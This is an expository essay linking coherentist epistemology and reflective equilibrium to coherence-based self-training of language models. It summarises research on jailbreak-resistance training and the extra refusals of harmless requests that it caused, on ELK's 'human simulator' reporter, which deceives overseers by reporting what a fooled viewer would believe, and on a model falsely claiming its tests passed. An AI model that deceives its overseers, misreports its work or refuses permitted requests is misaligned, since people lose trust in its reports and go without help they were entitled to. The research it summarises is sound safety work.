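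Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, some with more than one style of prompt. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles and concerned events after the models' training data ended. A program combined them into groups of logically related questions, and each model answered every question separately. The researchers then compared inconsistency with the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes.

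The table shows some of the correlations, with inconsistency measured by the guaranteed profit. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability (Cond) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

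Cond had the strongest correlation with forecasting accuracy on the website questions and nearly the strongest on the news questions. Perhaps this is because a forecaster needs a fairly good picture of how events are related to pass Cond, whereas always answering 50% is enough to pass the first two simple checks. General ability doesn't fully explain the correlations, since scores on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, correlated less strongly with forecasting accuracy than Cond did. The MMLU correlations were 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

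The study included few forecasters, however, all of them from 2024 or earlier, and excluded any that did worse than always answering 50%. More capable models tend to be better at both consistency and forecasting, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found, on a different task, almost no correlation between accuracy on TruthfulQA and giving the same answer to reworded questions.

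Paleka and colleagues then tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. For each question, a program generated related questions, had GPT-4o mini forecast them all, and calculated the consistent forecasts that a trader would use to bet against the originals. It then replaced the model's forecast with the trader's. Repeating this up to four times made forecasts more consistent on the checks that the program used, but did not reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

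This is consistent with de Finetti's theorem, which guarantees that the trader's forecasts will have a better total score than the originals across the whole group of related questions. The program keeps the new forecast for only one of those questions, and that forecast may be worse than the original. The guaranteed gain is also small when a typical inconsistency is worth only a few hundredths in profit.

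The correlation between consistency and accuracy is useful for comparing forecasters that were not trained to pass consistency checks. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 such checks on questions that will be settled by 2028, so that people can compare long-range forecasters before the outcomes are known. They warn that a model trained on such checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better.

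### Training models to be consistent

Training for consistency can work well when people know which of two inconsistent answers is likely to be better. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it to train models to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. A sycophantic model gives a wrong answer because the user seems to favor it. A jailbreak is a way of wording a harmful request, for example as part of a role-play, so that a model complies when it would normally refuse.

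One method, bias-augmented consistency training, has four steps:

1. Take a plain question, such as a multiple-choice question about science.
2. Record the model's own answer.
3. Add a misleading cue to the question, such as a remark that the user likes a particular wrong answer.
4. Train the model to give its recorded answer to the altered question.

A second method trains the model so that its internal activations on the altered prompt match those on the plain one. It compares activations only over the text that both prompts end with.

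The table shows how often three of the models resisted the user's wrong suggestion on MMLU questions, and how accurate they were on the same questions without it. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Resisted: before | Resisted: answer training | Resisted: activation training | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: answer training | Accuracy: activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
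| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

Both methods made the two Gemma models much less sycophantic without reducing their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve and became slightly less accurate. The training against sycophancy removes the influence of the user's opinion, but it doesn't require the recorded answers to be correct, so it can also teach a model to stick to its own mistakes.

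The effect on jailbreaks was larger. On one set of harmful requests, answer training reduced the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash fulfilled from 67.8% to 2.9%, while activation training reduced it only to 52.2%. But after answer training the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. On one test of these, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. A model that refused everything would be perfectly consistent, so a consistency score alone would not reveal these extra refusals.

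Irpan and colleagues chose which answers to train the model toward. For the jailbreak experiments, they kept only examples in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the altered one, and they trained it toward the refusals. Training it toward the answers to the altered prompts would have made it just as consistent but much less safe. They acknowledge that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe if it already behaves badly on the plain prompts.

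Factual errors can become consistent in the same way, as they did when Wang and colleagues rewarded a weak model for agreeing with itself. Anyone checking the model's final answers to each problem would have found hardly any contradictions.

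## What outside evidence coherence-based training needs

When a model makes the same mistake every time, its answers contain no contradiction that would reveal the mistake, so people can find it only with evidence that doesn't come from the model. Coherentists faced a similar problem with human beliefs, and most tried to solve it by giving observation a role in their theories.

### How coherentists let the world in

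BonJour's Observation Requirement says that a system must treat some spontaneous beliefs as reliable. It failed because an invented system could include the claim that it meets the requirement. Haack (1997), in *Reply to BonJour*, traces the failure to an ambiguity. If the system only has to contain the belief that some of its beliefs come from experience, the requirement is coherentist but doesn't guarantee any real observation. If some of the beliefs must actually come from experience, the requirement does guarantee it, but justification then depends on more than relations among beliefs, so the theory is no longer coherentist.

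During training, a model may write that it ran its code and every test passed when it ran nothing, and this claim will be fully consistent with the rest of its answer. The training program brings in outside evidence only if it runs the tests itself.

Another difficulty, which Bender describes in *Coherentism* (1996), is that a rule favoring perception and memory looks like an ad hoc addition to a coherence theory. Nobody would accept a similar rule favoring spontaneous wishful thinking. Some coherentists answer that our other beliefs support our trust in perception, but Bender leaves open whether they can defend this trust without circular reasoning.

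Thagard's principle of data priority is more direct, but it doesn't make observation reports final. A claim's acceptability also depends on how well it fits with other claims, so a report that conflicts with enough of them can still be rejected.

In *Clues to the Puzzle of Scientific Evidence*, Haack (2001) compares evidence to a crossword puzzle, in which the clues stand for experience and the entries for beliefs. How reasonable an entry is depends on how well it fits its clue and the entries that cross it, how plausible those crossing entries are independently of it, and how much of the puzzle is complete. The clues need no justification, because an experience, such as seeing a dog, is an event rather than a claim.

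A two-by-two crossword shows how clues and crossing entries work together. If the rows are AT and SO, the columns are AS and TO. If the top row is IT instead, the left column becomes IS. Both grids are fully coherent, so we need a clue to choose between them. The clue "neuter pronoun" for the top row rules out the first grid, and because the entries cross, it also settles the left column, even though we haven't read that column's clue.

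Haack's scientific example is a meteorite from Mars found in Antarctica in 1984. In 1996, researchers reported several possible signs of ancient life in it. They admitted that none was conclusive alone, but thought that early Martian life was the simplest explanation for all of them together. Two years later, other studies found that a significant amount of the meteorite's organic material was contamination from Earth, though they did not cover the most important molecules. The signs were evidence about Mars only if they came from Mars, however well they fitted together.

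Haack notes that science, unlike a crossword, has no published solution. Golden labels play the role of a published solution in training, but the tasks for which people most want self-training don't have them.

### Whether these theories are weak foundationalism

Critics often classify theories that give observation special standing as weak foundationalism. Haack rejects that label for her own theory, foundherentism. She argues that foundationalists let support run only from basic beliefs to the beliefs derived from them. She compares justification to a crossword, where support runs both ways between entries, and a solver may have to erase an entry that fits its clue well if it clashes with every entry that crosses it.

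BonJour answered that ordinary weak foundationalists already let other beliefs strengthen the basic ones. Haack calls this version "feeble foundationalism" and thinks it makes no sense, because on this view a person's other beliefs are irrelevant to the initial justification of "there's a dog in the room" but relevant to its further justification.

BonJour also asked where the other beliefs get the support they give, if coherence alone provides none. Haack replied that he had confused support with justification. In her view, beliefs can support one another, but this support alone cannot justify them. Tramel (2008) argued, as BonJour had suspected, that foundherentism is a kind of foundationalism.

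The dispute is largely about terminology, because both sides agree that empirical beliefs need input from experience. But it raises the practical question of whether training may revise an anchor that conflicts with the model's other labels. Mahbub and colleagues held their four true answers about Nigeria fixed, which made sense because they had looked them up. A tired annotator's labels are less reliable, and a method that can never revise them will copy the annotator's mistakes.

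### What each kind of anchor settles

An anchor may have to settle which concept the labels should follow and which end of the scale means "true". Over many rounds of training, the anchor may also have to keep the labels from drifting.

| Anchor | Which concept | Which end is "true" | Drift over rounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few labels | Rules out concepts that conflict with the labels | One reliable label is enough | Reveals drift if people keep testing against them | Concepts that agree on every labeled example |
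| Labels on easier tasks | Favors concepts that work on the easy task | Settled, if the concept carries over | The labels stay fixed | Whether the same concept applies to the hard task |
| Program tests and proof checkers | Fixes what counts as passing | Settled | Prevents drift in the standard, if the model can't alter the check | Whether passing is what people wanted |
| Written principles | Names the concept | Settled, if the model reads the words correctly | Needs repeated checks on how the model reads them | How the model applies the words to new cases |

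Programs can apply a check strictly, but people have to choose the check. If the only test of a sorting program is the list 3, 1, 2, a program that always outputs 1, 2, 3 will pass. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so it rejects persuasive but invalid arguments. But it can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof, because there are no such primes.

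Written principles are the easiest form of outside evidence to supply, but a model can also misinterpret them more easily than other forms. ICM's prompts name a concept such as correctness, but what the word covers depends on how the model interprets it. People can check that interpretation with examples for which the intended meaning and a likely misreading give different answers. They have to label these examples, so a written principle still requires at least a few labels.

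An anchor can also enter by accident, as when ICM's consistency rule for TruthfulQA used groupings from the answer key.

### How many labels it takes

Suppose a search has found eight coherent ways to label a large dataset. One is correct. The other seven follow features unrelated to the truth, such as text length, and each agrees with the truth on half the examples. We then obtain correct labels for ten examples chosen at random.

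1. An unrelated labeling matches one correct label with probability ½.
2. It matches all ten with probability (½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.
3. On average, 7/1,024, or about 0.007, of the seven rivals survive.

Counting the reverse of each rival as well doubles this to 0.014. The reverse of the true labeling fails on the first label.

Many more unrelated rivals would make little difference. On average, ten labels would leave about 977 of a million rivals, and thirty would leave about 0.001. So Farquhar and colleagues' worry that a model represents many truth-like features is less serious if those features really are unrelated to the truth.

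Coherence is why a few correct labels can be enough. If every possible labeling of 1,000 examples were a candidate, ten correct labels would leave 2⁹⁹⁰ possibilities. The search reduces the candidates to a few that each follow a single concept, and the correct labels then determine which one to keep, much as one clue settled two entries in the small crossword.

Rivals that agree with the truth on more examples are harder to expose. If a rival agrees with the truth on a fraction q of the examples, the probability that it matches all n labels in a random sample is qⁿ. The table shows the smallest n for which the chance of exposing the rival is at least 95%.

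| Agreement with the truth | Random labels needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 100% wherever people can check | No number is enough |

The fourth row includes the important practical case of detecting rare malicious computer commands. If one command in a hundred is malicious, labeling every command "safe" is correct 99% of the time. Correct labels for ten randomly chosen commands usually won't expose the error, because about 90% of such samples contain no malicious command.

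Random sampling is wasteful when we already have the candidate labelings. We can compare them without outside information, find an example on which they disagree, and get one correct label for that example. This may be part of why true answers to the four worst-fitting questions about Nigeria helped Mahbub and colleagues so much more than answers to four random ones.

Real labels also contain mistakes. If 2% are wrong, a set of 59 has about a 70% chance of containing at least one mistake, so we can't discard a candidate labeling just because it conflicts with one label. Scattered mistakes do little harm, because the true labeling will still match the labels we have on most of the examples where it disagrees with another candidate. Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse, since a model may find a labeling that reproduces the pattern and matches every label we have.

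### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a rival that would agree with the truth wherever people can check. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor works out what the camera will show after any series of actions, and the AI chooses actions that lead to videos people like. Some of these actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To predict that video, the predictor must in some sense represent the theft.

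The designers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers will also be truthful in complicated ones. Two different kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

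| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in view | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| A thief takes it on camera | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | "No" | "Yes" | No |

Adding more labels can't rule out the human simulator, because it matches each label with probability 1 and therefore matches all n labels with probability 1ⁿ = 1. If the labelers make mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator does, because only the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

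The argument doesn't show that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for any conceivable case in which a method would fail, and they grant that translating may be the more natural way to answer. But no one could tell from the labels or the training score which reporter the training had produced.

One response is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewers. For example, a trusted person could secretly tamper with the camera and then report what really happened. This would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates the best reasoning any human could do from the same video and actions. A more capable AI might also tamper with the camera in a way that no human understands.

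Another response is to penalize inconsistency. If two situations are almost identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where people can see it, people have reason to suspect it is a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reply with a version of the alternative-systems objection, that a bad reporter could learn to give answers that pass every consistency check people can apply. They suspect such answers always exist, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth.

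Consistency checks might still help. If a false story has to stay consistent across a vast number of other possible questions, honest answers may take less computation, and training might then favor them. Christiano and colleagues argue against this but consider their argument far from conclusive. They also examined penalties for complex reporters and for slow ones, and for each penalty they found a conceivable case in which it would fail.

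The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could get this reward by using that state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that fit the video.

### Misleading features, rare cases and unanswerable questions

More ordinary rivals already cause problems in experiments. Canavan and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks are too easy for label-free methods. These benchmarks usually have no feature more salient than truth, about as many true examples as false ones, and an answer to every question. They built datasets that each lacked one of these advantages.

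The researchers compared prompting methods, including bootstrapping, with several kinds of probe. Some probes, such as those from contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis, learned without labels. Another learned from labeled examples of easy claims that one number is larger than another, and the researchers then tested it on harder claims. They used correct labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", so the results for those probes are somewhat better than the methods could achieve without labels.

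For the first challenge, Llama 3.1 8B had to judge which of two solutions to a school arithmetic problem was correct. Canavan and colleagues added a distraction to a randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given that solution's answer, the accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers think the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

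The next dataset, LIAR, contains political statements whose leaning is uncorrelated with their factual correctness. Nearly all the methods labeled these statements by political leaning when the prompt asked about factual correctness. The only exceptions were ensembles of probes from principal component analysis.

The probe trained on number comparisons also failed here, although its training labels were about truth. Number comparisons have no political leaning, so labels on them could not teach the probe to ignore it. The prompts stated the intended concept in plain words, but they did not rule out political leaning either.

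Comments from a news site gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as, or better than, they matched explicitness.

The second challenge was a training set in which one kind of example is rare or missing. Canavan and colleagues collected sequences of ten computer commands, most of them written by GPT-4o mini. In some sequences the model was doing an assigned task honestly, and in others it was also trying to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

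When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, the probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, while no other method exceeded 0.75. The imbalance couldn't hurt this probe because it wasn't trained on the command sequences. With the 8B model, it reached only 0.67, although contrast-consistent search could reach 0.75 on balanced data. Whether labels on an easy task carry over to a hard one therefore depends on the model as well as the labels.

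The dataset may also have made the task easier, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method could therefore gain some accuracy just by detecting a difference in style. Even so, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the unsupervised methods did poorly on balanced data too. They attribute this to salient features such as length, which was similar for safe and malicious sequences and so could not distinguish them.

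Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On arithmetic, contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis did worse when every solution in the training set was correct, as the researchers expected. But when every solution was wrong, they did at least as well as on balanced data. This is surprising because every text that called a solution correct was then false and every text that called one incorrect was true, so subtracting each group's average activation should have removed the difference between true and false.

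The third challenge mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions scores in between. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues took an equal mixture of the two kinds of score and calculated how much of its variance came from variation among the arithmetic scores:

relative confidence = ½ Var(arithmetic) / Var(mixture)

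This measure is 100% if arithmetic scores are split equally between +1 and −1 and opinions all get 0. It is 50% if opinion scores are also split equally between +1 and −1. If the two kinds of score have the same average, 60% means that opinion scores are spread about 82% as widely as arithmetic scores. Every method without labels for the task itself scored below 60%, including some that ranked arithmetic solutions well. Bootstrapping labeled all the politically liberal answers as correct, while some unsupervised probes instead learned to tell arithmetic from politics.

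The researchers tried two remedies. The first was an ensemble that combines many probes, in the hope that at least some have found truth. One version reverses each new probe's answers unless they agree with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples. This is a vote among probes, so it can fail when most of them respond to the same misleading feature. Another version gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy labeled task. The second remedy was a hybrid that trains one probe on both the easy labels and the loss from contrast-consistent search.

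Both remedies helped in some cases. Ensembles of probes from principal component analysis avoided the political mistake on LIAR but made the corresponding mistake about toxicity. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. The study did not include fine-tuning, and mixing arithmetic with political opinions is artificial, so these results don't show that every label-free method would fail the same way.

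### Adding a few labels to self-training

Several recent methods add labels to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In its usual form, a program rewards a model when its final answer matches the known correct one or its code passes a set of tests. *DE-Venus* (2026) treats training with few, no or unreliable labels as versions of one problem that differ mainly in how much supervision is available and how reliable it is.

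In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mix of labeled and unlabeled problems. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabeled problems, best label-free method | 38.3 |
| 1,000 labeled problems | 39.4 |
| The same 1,000 plus 3,000 unlabeled, best simple combination | 40.0 |
| The same 1,000 plus 3,000 unlabeled, TraPO | 42.6 |

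A thousand labels were worth more than 45,000 unlabeled problems. But simply rewarding correct answers on the labeled problems and confident ones on the rest added only 0.6 points to what the labels achieved alone. Yang and colleagues gained more by using the labels to decide which unlabeled problems to trust:

1. The model first trains on labeled problems only. After each pass, the method records what share of its answers to each problem are correct.
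2. For each unlabeled problem, it records the share that agree with the majority.
3. It compares how the two kinds of record change over time.
4. It trains on the unlabeled problems whose records look most like those of the labeled ones.

Suppose correctness on the labeled problems rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6. An unlabeled problem on which agreement rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7 has a similarity of 0.997 to that pattern, while one on which agreement stays at 0.9 has a similarity of 0.93. The method may therefore avoid problems on which the model was certain from the start. This is only an indirect check, because agreement on a wrong answer can also rise from 0.3 to 0.7.

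The method beat ordinary training on 45,000 labeled problems while using 4,000 labeled and 12,000 unlabeled ones. *GeoMin* (2026) also reports better results than full supervision while using only 10% of the labels. It compares the internal features of correct and incorrect responses to labeled problems, and uses the difference to judge when the model's own rewards are reliable. These gains probably come partly from choosing better training problems, since more correct labels should not in themselves make a model worse.

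Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied which labels are most worth obtaining. When they trained Qwen3 models on majority votes, the models' accuracy rose and then collapsed. The votes had been getting less accurate before the collapse. Training stayed stable when they removed the problems on which the vote was wrong, which is good evidence that the wrong votes caused the collapse.

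Correct labels for a random selection of the wrong votes did not prevent it. Labels helped much more on problems where they changed training the most. To measure that change, Wang and colleagues standardize each problem's rewards by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, once with the correct label and once with the majority's, then calculate the distance between the two lists.

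In the earlier example, two of ten responses are right, three share a wrong answer, and the other five each give a different wrong answer. With the correct label, the two right responses get +2 and the rest get −0.5. With the majority label, the three that share a wrong answer get about +1.53 and the rest get −0.65. The distance between these two lists of values is 5.2. If none of the ten responses were right, the correct label would give them all 0, and the distance would be 3.2. If the majority answer were right, the distance would be 0. The most valuable labels are therefore for problems that the model sometimes solves but usually gets wrong in the same way.

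Calculating this distance requires the correct label, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to estimate it, using the labels they had already collected. The method then uses the vote's answer for some problems, collects labels for those where a correction seems most valuable, and drops the rest. With labels for 20% of the problems, it consistently outperformed test-time reinforcement learning and came much closer to the results of full supervision.

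Random labels fail here even though a few of them were very informative in the earlier arithmetic. In that example, each candidate labeling followed one concept throughout, so a label on one example was evidence about all the others. The correct answer to one mathematics problem is little evidence about the answer to the next, so labels have to correct mistakes one at a time, and it matters much more which mistakes they correct.

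Some tasks provide outside evidence. In *DecomposeRL* (2026), a model checks claims against a document by breaking each claim into questions. Three of the seven rewards require a known correct verdict. When a claim has none, the method replaces one of those three rewards with one based on the model's majority verdict. Agreement among the model's verdicts is a better guide here than in a closed loop, because the evidence is in a document the model did not write.

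### Conditions for a useful anchor

These results suggest six conditions for an anchor:

- Training must not be able to change it. Majority votes became less accurate along with the model, whereas votes that Shafayat and colleagues took once from the original model kept training much more stable.
- It must separate the intended concept from its likely rivals. Labels on number comparisons were correct, but they could not tell factual accuracy from political leaning.
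- It must include the rare cases that matter. If one command in a hundred is malicious, it takes 299 random labels to have a 95% chance of including even one.
- Its mistakes must not form a pattern that a model can learn. Labels from people whom a camera can fool favor a human simulator.
- The training method must use it to judge the unlabeled examples. Simply adding unlabeled problems to 1,000 labeled ones gained 0.6 points, while using the labels to select among them gained 3.2.
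- People must keep some of it out of training. Shafayat and colleagues needed correct answers to only 1% of their problems to tell when accuracy had peaked.

The last condition is hardest to meet on the tasks for which people most want self-training. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for other AI systems breaking the law in ways humans would not notice. Nobody has correct labels for such cases, so a bad detector could go unnoticed until it failed disastrously. They recommend first testing methods on tasks that people can check and that contain the same difficulties, though the real task may have others that nobody thought to include.

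## Moral judgments, where there is no observation to check against

A camera can show whether a thief took a diamond, but not whether taking it was wrong. Moral questions therefore lack the input from experience that BonJour, Haack and Thagard all wanted. Yet developers need models to answer such questions. Wen and colleagues, for example, trained an assistant without human labels by using the pretrained model's judgments about which replies were better, and those judgments are partly moral.

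### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers make their judgments cohere by a method that Nelson Goodman described in 1955 as a way to justify logic. We justify a rule of inference by showing that it fits the particular inferences we accept, and we justify a particular inference by showing that it follows the rules. Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium* reports that Goodman conceded this "looks flagrantly circular". He defended the method because we can revise either the rule or the inference when they conflict.

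In the method called reflective equilibrium, we start with our judgments about what is right, look for principles that would explain them, and adjust both until they agree. John Rawls named the method and applied it to ethics in 1971. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

Suppose Ann thinks it is wrong to lie to get a job or to spare a friend's feelings, but fine to lie to a burglar about where she keeps her money. She could change her mind about the burglar and adopt the principle that lying is always wrong. Or she could change her mind about the friend and adopt the principle that lying is wrong only when it harms an innocent person. Either way, she revises one judgment and has a coherent view, but the two views disagree about both the friend and the burglar.

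If Ann only matches principles to her existing judgments, she reaches what Rawls called a narrow equilibrium. He preferred a wide one, an idea that Norman Daniels developed further. To reach it, she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about matters such as psychology and the role of morality in society. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives an example of how such reflection can change a judgment. Many people at first think that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. But everyone ages, so a rule that favored the young might treat everyone equally if it applied throughout their lives. After considering this, some people accept rationing by age in some circumstances.

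Daniels added that a background theory must have some support besides the judgments it is supposed to back up. If Ann believed a theory of human nature only because it condemned lying to friends, the theory would give her no further reason to condemn such lying. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* relates this worry about circular support to ICM, in which two labels can support each other.

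### Whether the method only tidies up prejudice

Richard Brandt and Richard Hare objected that our moral judgments have no credibility to begin with. Many of them come from upbringing, superstition or historical accident, and making them fit together produces at best a coherent fiction. *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, identifies this as the moral counterpart of the isolation objection.

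Peter Singer based a similar objection on where particular judgments come from. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would not push a large person off a footbridge to stop it. Singer thinks the footbridge case triggers an emotional response that evolved when all violence was at close range. In his view, it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago.

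Rawls tried to keep bad judgments out from the start by admitting only considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. He also discarded judgments in which people had little confidence. But someone could meet all these conditions and still feel sure that killing at random was a duty. The confidence filter can even make matters worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical person on the far right who feels some hesitant attraction to equality. The filter would remove the hesitant judgments that favor equality and leave the confident far-right ones. Training methods that keep a model's most confident label whenever two labels conflict carry the same risk.

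Defenders of wide equilibrium reply that it can correct biased judgments later. If Singer is right about evolution, his theory becomes one of the background theories, and we may drop our judgment about the footbridge because of it. Singer complained that a method that absorbs every criticism this way is "close to vacuous". The reply also depends on people being able to notice their biases and compensate for them. A 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order and wording of moral cases influenced professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. ICM is even less likely to correct a bias, because its search includes no theory of where the model's judgments came from.

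A bolder reply is that observation has no advantage over moral judgment. Scientists also rely on theory to decide which observations to trust, and they sometimes reject an observation that conflicts with a good theory. Critics answer that we can explain how eyes detect objects, while nobody has explained how a moral judgment could detect wrongness. Defenders point out that we have no such explanation for mathematics or logic either, and Daniels thought it too early to demand one for ethics. The comparison with mathematics seems weak, because mathematicians who disagree about a proof can usually settle it by checking the steps, while people who disagree about morality often accept each other's reasoning but start from different premises.

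Brandt's own method has a similar weakness. He wanted people to expose their desires to as much fact and logic as possible and choose moral principles based on the desires that survived. But upbringing and society shape desires as much as they shape moral judgments, and facts and logic alone may not remove that influence.

Catherine Elgin holds that our initial judgments have a presumption in their favor, which later reflection can override. This view is close to weak foundationalism. It explains how coherence could add to the credibility of moral judgments, but it assumes that they have some credibility to begin with, which Brandt denied.

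### The coherent Caligula

The alternative-systems objection also has a moral version, in which two people start with different judgments and reach incompatible equilibria. T. M. Scanlon replied that using the method doesn't commit us to accepting everyone's results. He said we should find where the other person's reasoning diverged from ours and ask who made the better choice there, which may lead us to revise our own view. But when the divergence goes back to the starting judgments, we can only assess the other person's judgments by using our own.

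The hardest case is the ideally coherent Caligula, which philosophers often trace to Allan Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999). This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He makes no mistakes about the facts, his values never conflict, and no amount of reflection changes them.

Sharon Street, a constructivist, holds that a hypothetical Caligula has good reason to torture people. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes her definition, on which something is a reason for a person A if the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons". Caligula's judgment that he has reason to torture people passes this test. Street considers such a person possible but very unlike any actual human being. In her view, people share many reasons because they happen to share a human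 nature.

Other constructivists try to avoid this conclusion. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must also value the capacity to set goals, both in themselves and in other people, which would make Caligula incoherent. Critics reply that something can make valuing possible without being valuable itself (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructivism in Metaethics*, 2011).

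Moral realists hold that torture is wrong whatever Caligula thinks, so his system is false even though it is coherent. They can also appeal to cases in which coherent preferences seem irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. Street suggested that he would seem less irrational if we pictured him in detail, perhaps as someone who feels detached from pain every Tuesday and doesn't really suffer from it. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that this changes the example. Suppose he must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when we will trick him into believing it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. A man who was truly indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays would choose the intense suffering, and this still seems irrational.

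Realists then have to explain how we know that we are not in Caligula's position. Chappell sets out Street's challenge in *Knowing What Matters*. Many incompatible moral systems are coherent, and if natural causes shaped our moral beliefs while the moral facts played no part, it would be a "striking coincidence" if our beliefs were right. Parfit and other realists think it unreasonable to demand a defense of our moral judgments that assumes none of them. We could not defend our eyesight without trusting some observations either. That may be a fair reply to a skeptic, but Caligula could defend his own moral judgments in the same way.

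The dispute makes little difference to whether coherence is enough for training, because on either view the coherence score would not reveal bad labels. If realists are right, a model with Caligula's values would give coherent labels that were false. If Street is right, the labels might be true relative to those values, but people who don't share them would have no reason to want an assistant trained on them.

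### Simulations of reflective equilibrium

Few people start with values like Caligula's, so it matters whether more ordinary differences disappear on reflection. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published a computer model of the process in 2021. A simulated agent begins with commitments to some of the sentences in a small set, which arguments link together. It then alternates between two steps:

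1. It chooses the theory that best fits its current commitments.
2. It revises its commitments to fit the theory better.

The process stops when neither step changes anything. The agent's score depends on how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how much the theory explains with few principles, and how close the commitments stay to the original ones.

The starting point can therefore affect the result both by determining which theory the agent tries first and by remaining part of the score throughout. In Andreas Freivogel's later simulations (2023), the model often brought agents with different starting views closer together but did not lead them all to the same equilibrium. These results do not support the claim that reflection always produces agreement, or the claim that it can justify anything. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* notes that such simulations use very simple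 sets of beliefs and usually involve no learning, so they are weak evidence about people or language models.

A pretrained model already contains a very wide range of human opinion, so the judgments that a coherence search draws out of it may resemble those of at least some of the people who wrote its training text.

### What moral benchmarks measure

Alizadeh and colleagues found that ICM's labels often matched people's moral judgments, and concluded that pretrained models have hidden abilities in moral reasoning. How well their results support this conclusion depends on where the reference answers came from.

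The everyday judgments in their first benchmark came from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million. It was released as a description of what the participants thought, not as a guide to what is right. The second benchmark, ETHICS, has more than 130,000 scenarios. English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote the short ones, and longer ones came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. ETHICS includes only scenarios on which labelers largely agreed, for example four out of five.

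The study used pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. On the everyday scenarios in ETHICS, ICM raised Mistral's accuracy from 67% to 96%. On questions about duty and justice, such as whether an excuse for missing a meeting is reasonable, the larger Llama's accuracy rose from below 80% to 94%. The gains were smaller on questions about which of two situations is more pleasant, where the same model's accuracy rose from 76% to 82%.

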